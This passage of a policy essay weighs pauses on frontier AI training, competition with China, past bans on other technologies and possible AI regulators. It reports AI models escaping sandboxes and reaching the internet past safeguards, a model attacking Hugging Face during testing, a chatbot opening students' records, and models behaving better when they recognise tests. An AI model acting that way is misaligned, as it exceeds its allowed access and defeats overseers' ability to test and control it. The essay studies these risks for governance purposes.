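Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The details of the August pause come from Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it paused because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. By October, people outside the company were using Astra, according to AFP.

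The September delay followed another escape, in which an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI spent part of the time building stronger barriers. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an offline training environment and a test in which the company had its strongest models try to break out. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. OpenAI then set out how it would resume frontier training with better defences. The delay is more convincing than a general promise to be careful because it had a specific purpose.

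OpenAI said that it had paused "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). This counts against the view that companies will never act against their commercial interest, although another escape could have hurt OpenAI even more.

Anthropic's delay was different because, according to Amodei, it was proactive and did not follow a security incident or a credible concern about one (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The 14-day wait is an experiment that applies to models that advance the frontier. It is meant as a small first step towards preventing AI from building its own successors without human guidance.

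Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, calculates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The gain is small because researchers can keep improving their methods while the large run is on hold. This fits OpenAI's spending in 2024, when only about a tenth of its research computing went to the final runs behind its released models.

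Lifland expects the 14-day wait to achieve more if Anthropic keeps it up as AI takes over research. It would then delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle estimates of a very uncertain model, but a continued wait could plausibly achieve more than a late start to one run. A late start leaves the rest of the research going, while a continued wait affects how quickly each new model can speed up the next.

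Outsiders cannot easily confirm any of this. A company might delay a run because its chips were late or its data needed more work, and then call the delay a safety measure. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could check its account. OpenAI's latest proposal is vaguer. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and asked all leading companies to agree on limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

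OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* proposes measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting limits that a company could cross only after proving it had better safeguards. But as Constantin points out, the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Perplexity may also miss important progress, since reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI also defends commercial competition in the post, arguing that it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The company wants competition to continue within limits, but so far it has not proposed anyone to enforce them.

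### Would a halt hand the lead to China?

An American law could settle the problem between OpenAI and Anthropic by binding both. The most common objection to a national halt is that it could not bind Chinese companies. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Competition with China is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It is a much weaker argument against short delays. If Lifland is right that a six-week delay in pre-training sets progress back by two or three days, Anthropic gave up less than 2% of a six-month lead. By that calculation, such a short delay does little to improve safety or to help China catch up.

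The United States could also slow China without an agreement, by restricting chips. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten chip controls. As long as Chinese companies depend on foreign chips or memory, American companies can take somewhat more time. But the extra time is limited, and each side might use it to catch up or get ahead instead of working on safety.

Mutual limits would avoid this. The payoff table applies to two countries much as it does to two companies, except that no higher government can fine them, so they would have to rely on verification and the threat to resume. ABC News describes several possible agreements that Amodei ranks by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that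 improves itself would be harder still.

Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep enough to deter an attack. He argues that each side would give up little of its advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." The comparison fits the limit's purpose better than its verification, because inspectors can count missiles, but a training method gives them nothing to count and a country can copy it without building anything new.

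Lifland considers this approach too cautious. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, and so would probably require international coordination. He would have the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show Beijing that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. China could use the pause to catch up while pretending to consider the offer. A short pause with a public deadline would limit how far it could catch up, but would also be a weaker sign that the United States was serious.

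China's first response was discouraging. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused American companies of "fearmongering" after Amodei's September essay, and White reported that China had no plans to slow down. But Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, warned at about the same time that AI could threaten the Communist Party, so Beijing may have its own reasons to want limits. Guo was also answering an American executive who wanted to keep export controls, so his response is weak evidence of what China would accept in exchange for something it wanted.

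### What the talks with China produced

After President Xi's state visit to the United States in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel, which he called a hotline. If one country's AI system escaped and attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident before anyone retaliated.

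Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*, but he gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

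Neither meeting led to a public limit on training, a register of chips or a plan for inspections. Officials can use the hotline to report an accident in an American or Chinese data centre, but those who take the call still cannot check what the chips there are doing.

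## What happened when other technologies were banned or paused?

Critics of a moratorium argue that a ban would bind only the companies and countries willing to obey it. Earlier bans and pauses on other technologies provide some evidence on this. Useful points of comparison are who did the work, how many people or groups did it, how easily outsiders could see it, whether people had a substitute, and how much money was at stake.

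### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment after a colleague objected. In July 1974 he and ten other American scientists asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

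The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and voted overwhelmingly for a statement that ended with the words "the pause is over", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). They agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated danger, and to keep deferring a few experiments. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted the agreement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The restrictions stayed largely unchanged until the end of 1978.

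Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium. Berg organised it and is not a neutral witness, but biologists had little reason to cheat. Their careers depended on publishing results, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed that they had done it. They were also giving up only a few experiments for a few months. Berg adds that the technology has caused no documented harm to public health since, so the pause may not have prevented any harm.

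The rules came under more strain once there was money to make. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded Genentech in 1976. Early the next year, researchers at Boyer's university who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the resulting material for about a month after discovering the mistake, and eventually destroyed it.

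Genentech legally avoided NIH's strictest precautions by having chemists build an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not cover. The precautions applied to genes taken from living things because these might contain an unknown virus. A compute threshold would give AI companies a similar reason to look for ways to get the same result with less computing power.

Private companies without federal grants did not have to follow the NIH guidelines. Cities filled part of this gap. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months while a board of residents, including clerical workers and physicians, considered the risks. The city then wrote its own rules, which also applied to companies. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that biotechnology firms came to welcome such rules because the rules made the public's reaction easier to predict.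 By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had passed such rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted many of those companies anyway, but the rules did not drive the industry out.

The NIH guidelines are still in place half a century after the pause ended. In August 2026, the agency proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biological hazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

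### Stopping research by stopping the money

The US government used its control of research grants to pause some gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger abilities. Some of these experiments make a virus spread more easily so researchers can learn how a pandemic might begin. In October 2014, after several safety failures at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for selected work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022).

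The health department resumed funding in December 2017 under a new system that required a panel to examine any proposal likely to create a more dangerous version of a virus that could cause a pandemic. The panel reviewed only four projects before the system ended. *Research Reviews*, a page from the department's preparedness office (ASPR), reports that the panel accepted two with changes and found the riskiest parts of the other two unacceptable. The rules may have deterred scientists from proposing dangerous work, or the definition of which proposals needed review may have missed most of it. The Congressional Research Service found no public data on how many proposals researchers had withdrawn.

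The definition became a political issue after COVID-19. NIH had funded a study of bat coronaviruses that involved scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some critics argued that both the pause and the later reviews should have covered the study, but NIH said it did not meet the criteria for either. An AI regulator could face a similar dispute over whether a company's experiment counted as a forbidden training run.

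In July 2026 the US government went further and banned federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires scientists to stop work that unexpectedly meets the definition and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report such work, they and their institution can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. ASM, the main American society for microbiologists, objected that the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

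These penalties work only on people who want federal money. According to a footnote in the policy, Congress would have to pass a law to stop privately funded work. Institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, and they risk losing eligibility for future grants if they refuse. That threat may frighten a university biologist, but OpenAI and Google pay for their own training runs, so the government would need a different power to stop them.

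### The ban that large companies accepted

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a ban on something that large companies sold at a profit. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and electronics. The original treaty required a 50% cut in production over about a decade. Governments later agreed to phase out CFCs almost entirely, by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 elsewhere.

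DuPont, an American chemical company, supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs and earned $600 million a year from them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. At first it resisted deep cuts. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the scientific evidence did not point to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", the article reported. Later that month, after new findings about the extent of ozone loss, the company announced that it would stop making the most damaging CFCs.

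The new evidence was one reason, but Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont was also pursuing its economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules would create a market for newer chemicals that DuPont and a few other producers could supply. Company officials thought replacements for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, but DuPont accepted the ban because it expected to have something else to sell. CFCs also made up only about 2% of its sales, so it could have survived without them.

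The Montreal Protocol gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to other chemicals. Eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

Someone broke the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11, an ozone-destroying chemical. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced that CFC-11 emissions had risen. Between 2014 and 2016 they were 25% above the 2002–2012 average (NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*). Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. The region was emitting about 7,000 tonnes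 a year more than before, out of a global increase of 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes (Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*).

The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers of CFC-11, as Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reported, and global emissions of the gas fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019. This is a rare case in which outsiders detected a violation inside a powerful country and the country corrected it. They could detect it without permission to enter Chinese factories because CFC-11 drifts across borders.

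Even so, detection took about five years after emissions began to rise. Scientists could not locate the source of the remaining increase because they had too few measuring stations. Matthew Rigby, who led the 2019 study, said nobody was monitoring large parts of the world, such as Africa, India and South America (Morton, 2019, *Banned CFC emissions tracked to eastern China*). Training an AI model releases no comparable gas to detect. Taking five years to detect a violation would also be far too slow for a halt to AI, since a few months of secret work could be enough to take the lead.

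### Weapons that states promised to give up

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest case of a ban that restrained the countries that obeyed it but failed to stop one that cheated. It came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and claimed to make civilian medicines.

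The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at its Biopreparat agency, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited the programme.

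Biological weapons research resembles AI development in that a forbidden laboratory looks much like a lawful one from outside. The case also supports the use of whistleblowers, although this one came forward 14 years after the treaty took effect. It is weaker evidence about a treaty with inspectors, which the convention lacks and which Scher and colleagues propose for AI. Governments tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared for companies' trade secrets, an objection AI companies would also raise.

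The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a voluntary pause in nuclear testing in 1958 that lasted almost three years. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the next month it exploded the largest bomb ever built. It had evidently kept preparing during the pause. A company could likewise prepare during a halt to large training runs by continuing its smaller experiments.

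In 1963 the three countries agreed a more durable ban, which covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Soviet Union and the United States then carried out more than a thousand underground tests between them. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop weapons development. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, since neither had signed.

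A treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in 1996. It still has no legal force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Most countries have observed it anyway. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and from then until 2025 only North Korea openly did so. The treaty's monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests, but detection did not deter a government prepared to accept sanctions. The established nuclear powers gave up less by not testing than it may seem, because they had data from earlier tests and could use supercomputers to study their weapons.

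### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy but carried no serious penalty. Many scientists abroad had also opposed such experiments. *Trust in Science*, written before the births, compares their campaign for a ban with the events before Asilomar: scientists held informal discussions, published a letter and then organised a large conference.

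The results, however, were different. The people who agreed to the rules at Asilomar included most of those able to do the experiments. By 2018 gene editing was cheap, and a small team with access to a fertility clinic could use it without attracting attention. Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans, but none warned the public. He was apparently drawn more by the prospect of fame than by money, and he revealed the experiment himself.

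A Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. These penalties may deter others, but they came too late to prevent the births of three gene-edited children, the third in 2019. Open-weight AI models present a similar problem, since a rule that a few large firms obey may not stop a small team that can already run and modify the models.

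### Which features went with success

The table compares the cases with frontier AI. The entries are rough judgements, particularly those on visibility.

| Case | Who did the work | How many | Visibility | Substitute | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | University scientists | A small field | High among scientists | Other experiments | Little at first | Pause held |
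| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Publicly funded laboratories | 18 projects | High to the funder | Some safer experiments | Research grants | Paid work paused, apart from exemptions |
| CFCs, from 1987 | Chemical companies | A few large producers | High, but slow | New chemicals, within years | $2.7 billion a year | Production almost ended, with one large known breach |
| Biological weapons, from 1975 | States | A few programmes | Very low | Other weapons | Military advantage | Secret Soviet programme |
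| Nuclear tests, from 1963 | States | Fewer than ten | High | Underground tests, then simulation | Military advantage | Fallout fell; weapons development continued |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | A small team | Many could do it | Very low before the announcement | Other ways to avoid HIV | Little | Ban broken |
| Frontier AI | Companies | About five leading developers | High for large sites, low for the work inside | Existing models, in part | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year | No ban yet |

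Whether outsiders can see the banned work seems to matter most. The two bans that failed most clearly covered work that was hidden from outsiders, who in both cases learned about it from someone who had taken part. The number of people involved matters less by itself, because very few governments had large biological weapons programmes and one of them still cheated. The ban on CFCs succeeded even though a lot of money was at stake, but the companies expected to replace much of what they lost.

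Someone must also have the power and the will to act on a violation once it is detected. China's government could close illegal CFC factories because it wanted to remain in good standing under the treaty and lost little by closing them. No outside government could shut down North Korea's nuclear weapons program in the same way.

Six cases are too few to show how much each feature contributes, since five features give 32 combinations even if each has only two possible values. The successful cases also had several advantages at once, so a ban with only one of them might fail. And success meant different things in different cases. The recombinant DNA pause had to last only until a conference, while the Montreal Protocol had to permanently end an industry's main product.

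### How far AI resembles these cases

Frontier AI resembles CFCs most in the number of large producers and differs most in what those producers would lose. CFCs made up only 2% of DuPont's sales, and the company could expect to sell a replacement. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on their models and could sell nothing else in place of a more capable one. The CFC market was worth $2.7 billion a year in 1988, or perhaps $7 billion in today's money. Five large technology companies were on course to spend about a hundred times that on equipment and buildings in 2026.

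Existing models are arguably the substitute, since companies could keep selling them during a halt to training. A halt might also protect the leading firms from newcomers. Both effects could make a short halt easier to accept. But investors have paid for growth that today's models may not deliver, and competitors with weaker models would have a strong reason to keep training until they caught up.

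Nuclear weapons are a more popular comparison, but in some ways a worse one. States built nearly all of them, whereas companies build most frontier models and sell them to the public. This makes a domestic ban on AI easier to enforce, since the US government can order OpenAI to stop but could never have ordered the Soviet Union to. The advantage largely disappears between countries, because a government that sees its companies as national assets may protect them. Nuclear explosions are also easier to detect than training runs, because they shake the ground thousands of kilometres away.

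Asilomar appeals as a model for AI because the experts themselves raised the alarm, as some AI developers have done. But in 2004 Berg doubted that its approach would work for newer controversies such as stem cells and genetically modified crops, where economic interests and moral disagreements were already strong. His point about economic interests applies even more strongly to AI, because AI developers already have companies to protect, while the scientists of 1974 agreed to their pause before they had any.

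### The cases that nobody remembers

A list of famous bans can make restraint look too easy because it leaves out proposals that never became bans, such as the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have placed atomic energy under international control. It also leaves out technologies that people quietly abandoned, which can make restraint look too hard. The legal scholar Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though many still need checking.

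Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay based on this work, argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens because dangerous weapons that were never built get little attention in history. Edward Teller, for example, planned a nuclear bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past planning. Governments began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

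Many of these projects might have ended even if nobody had tried to restrain them. Engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft partly because of the cost. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to cultural reasons, but their batteries were also much worse than petrol engines for long journeys. If a technology failed because it was expensive or worked badly, its history provides little evidence about whether governments could stop one that works well and earns money.

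We also have no count of failed attempts to restrain a technology, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 160 cases. They do disprove the claim that people always build whatever they can. But Maas accepts that AI lacks several features that made past restraint easier. Abandoned projects often needed years of work before they could produce anything useful, belonged to a single institution, or met strong public dislike. AI companies can sell each improvement, and many institutions are working on AI at once.

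### Could a treaty punish a company?

Most arms control treaties bind states, so it is unclear how an AI treaty would deal with a private firm. In February 2025, the Australian researcher Oscar Pearce suggested that the designers of such a treaty study the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, he worries that a company could do forbidden work in a country with weak rules and then profit from the result elsewhere. He calls this the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole" and doubts that each country could investigate a company's operations worldwide.

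Pearce would borrow two features of the court. One is complementarity, under which the court takes a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to pursue it properly. For AI, American officials would have the first chance to deal with an American company, and an international body would step in if they protected it. The other is a set of duties to cooperate. Investigators would need evidence from several countries if a forbidden project had its data centre in one, its researchers in another and its headquarters in a third.

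He acknowledges that the ICC cannot try companies, that it tries crimes far worse than an oversized training run, and that governments are unlikely to give such a court power over AI. A bigger obstacle is that the United States, China and Russia have not joined the ICC. The court also has no police and relies on its members to make arrests. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest President Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2024, despite the court's warrant.

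Under the Montreal Protocol, each government controlled its own producers, and members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. An AI treaty could similarly ban the sale of any model that a company had trained in violation of the rules. This would make moving to a country with weak laws less profitable, without requiring an international court.

However, it would be harder to enforce than the ban on CFCs. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for the chemical, but nobody can reliably tell from a finished model how much computing power was used to train it. The members of the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with goods made using CFCs that no longer contained any, and decided in 1993 that restricting imports of such goods was not feasible. Sellers of AI models would therefore have to prove how they had trained them, using records that inspectors had checked during training.

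## What would an independent and transparent AI regulator do?

A regulator would let companies keep training and selling AI models as long as they followed its rules. To enforce them, it would need legal powers to investigate and make companies change what they were doing. Nobody yet has all these powers over frontier AI, although the European Union's AI Office gained several of them in August 2026.

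### The powers a regulator needs

A regulator first needs a right to information. It should be able to demand documents and logs, question staff, and enter offices and data centres uninvited. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) gives an example of what outsiders miss without this right. A university had asked August, who audits AI systems, to review a chatbot that answered general questions about dates and organisation. The chatbot had been opening students' personal records. Engineers had noticed this in the access logs and fixed it, but no rule required them to record it. August learned of it only because the university had volunteered for an audit.

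August wants companies to register frontier models before deploying them, and auditors to examine testing environments as well as finished products. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an auditor who looked only at products would have missed the problem. As an auditor, August has an obvious interest in more audits, but product audits do leave this gap.

The regulator also needs to test models before release. Its testers would, for example, try to get a model to help with a biological weapon or break into a computer. Even a large test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If testers run 10,000 independent trials and the model never does anything dangerous, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model given 100 million similar tasks a day could still fail up to about 30,000 times. The real risk could be higher if the model behaves better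 when it recognises a test. Britain's AI Security Institute checks whether models can recognise tests (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026).

Because tests miss things, companies should also have to report incidents, both during a model's development and once it is in use. A reporting law has to define an incident, set a deadline and name someone to receive the report. August would include near misses, in which a model does something it shouldn't but causes no harm, because the same behaviour might cause harm next time.

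Publishing the findings lets customers and outside experts check the regulator's work. It also tells other companies what standard they have to meet.

If a model turns out to be dangerous, the regulator must be able to order the company to improve the model's safeguards, restrict who can use it or withdraw it. Nobody can recall open weights once they are published, so the regulator has to act before then.

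Finally, the regulator must be able to penalize companies that hide information or ignore an order. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative proposal from June 2026, would tie fines to a company's worldwide revenue and increase them for repeated violations. A Senate bill from September would cap fines at $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A year-long violation would then cost at most about $91 million, which is too little to deter a company that stood to gain billions.

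### Independence, transparency and secrets

Independence depends on who can put pressure on the regulator. Its leaders are harder to pressure if they serve fixed terms and a president or minister can remove them only for misconduct. Independence also depends on who funds the regulator. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, is funded through a trust to which only Meta contributes. Just Security found that this had not compromised the board but called it a vulnerability, and suggested that companies pay into a public-interest fund instead. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that the industry would fund but not govern, according to *Please Look Up*. He modelled it partly on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

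A transparent regulator lets outsiders check its work by publishing its rules in advance and its evidence and reasons afterwards. Independence doesn't guarantee this, because officials with secure jobs can still decide everything in private. An agency that publishes all its decisions also isn't independent if a minister dictates them. The June order against Anthropic's models was neither independent nor transparent, because a member of the president's cabinet issued it without publishing the evidence.

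A transparent regulator should still keep some things secret. Publishing a model's weights or a company's security arrangements would help thieves. Details of a successful attack would help criminals, and a company that knew the test questions in advance could train its model to pass. But the regulator can publish the standard it applied, the kinds of test it ran, the result and its reasons.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has shown one way to handle confidential information. It reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research, and the company let it read five passages that were missing from the public version. Anthropic also gave it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers try to mark each conclusion that rests on evidence the public cannot see,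 so that readers know where they have to trust METR.

Technology can reduce how much an AI company and its evaluator need to trust each other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the owner cannot read. Both sides first approved the code that would run there. Google then sent in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sent in encrypted questions, so neither saw the other's secrets. This is a small version of the trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart wanted for checking training runs. The pilot used a small model and a standard set of safety questions. It would be much harder to search for unexpected behaviour in this way when a model acts on its own.

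### A licensing agency

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to develop or operate powerful AI, and can lose that permission if it breaks the rules. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities".

Tom Wheeler, who ran the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, argued against licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Wheeler writes that these licences originally protected the public but came to protect the businesses that held them, which used their economic power to gain political power. He expects AI licences to shut out competitors in the same way.

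An AI agency would differ from the FCC, which has to refuse some applicants because radio frequencies are scarce. It could license every company that met its standards, but the cost of applying could still keep newcomers out. If a licence cost $20 million to obtain, OpenAI could easily afford it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend two-fifths of its money. The agency could exempt small developers, but Wheeler also objects to licences that cover only the largest companies, because less powerful models can cause harm too.

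Wheeler also objects that people would evade the system. The FCC once shut down an illegal radio station made up of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he predicts "pirate AI" based on open models. This is a good argument about running and modifying published models, but it does not apply to training a new frontier model, which takes a data centre that outsiders can usually find.

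Wheeler would have a new federal agency oversee the creation of standards for what AI does and enforce them for everyone. His favourite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio interference, but the FCC did not tell its manufacturer how to design it. This is closer to product approval than to requiring no permission, since the manufacturer has to show that its toy complies. Unlike a licence, the approval belongs to the product, and anyone can apply for it.

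In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues share Wheeler's concern about incumbents but advise against a new "super-agency" for AI. They judge each proposal by whether the necessary technology exists and whether a government agency could carry it out. Licensing has trouble on both counts, because it is hard to write one standard for a model that people use in thousands of ways, and an agency would struggle to supervise and enforce it.

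They also warn that a rule may fail to prevent the harm it targets. For example, controlling laboratories and the suppliers of raw materials may prevent biological weapons more effectively than controlling language models. This argument was stronger before models found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, since a cyberattack needs no laboratory. It is still a good reason to control suppliers as well as language models.

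### An approval agency on the aviation model

An approval agency examines each product instead of deciding which companies may operate. An airline, for example, cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an aviation regulator has certified the design. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied Anthropic's proposal in June, called for AI regulation modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

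Under his plan, a qualified third party would test each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government would study the results and could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. To limit abuse, the law would restrict this power to those four risks and include protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and report incidents promptly.

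Anthropic would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. This would exempt start-ups, but it might also exempt some capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold. As training methods improve, more equally capable models will fall below the threshold.

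*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. A regulator could then examine a company's experiments, security and internal tests even if no single training run crossed a threshold. This would help at OpenAI, where most research computing went to work other than final training runs. This approach would still miss a small company with an unusually good method.

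By November Amodei wanted the government to have more power. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what he now thinks a law should contain:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test each model, and the government could block its release, its internal use or its training.
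3. Embedded evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a new model could help to build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advanced across the industry.

The June plan let the government block only a model's public release. The attack on Hugging Face, in which one of the models was unreleased, is a good reason for the change. Amodei also wants decisions to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". His company made a similar complaint about the order of 12 June.

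According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the proposal would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the regulations. Keeping companies liable would give them a reason to fix dangers the regulator had not thought of. It also makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to get weak federal rules in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

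The biggest weakness of the aviation model is that AI has no agreed safety standard. Aircraft engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear, and they know a great deal about why aircraft crash. AI testers can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to do something dangerous, but they have no comparable way to show that it is safe. Amodei's four categories narrow the problem without solving it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's plan for federal rules on related grounds, saying that it looks like a list of duties but is really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". For example, somebody must write a standard before an auditor can certify that a company meets it.

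### Private assessors with government authorisation

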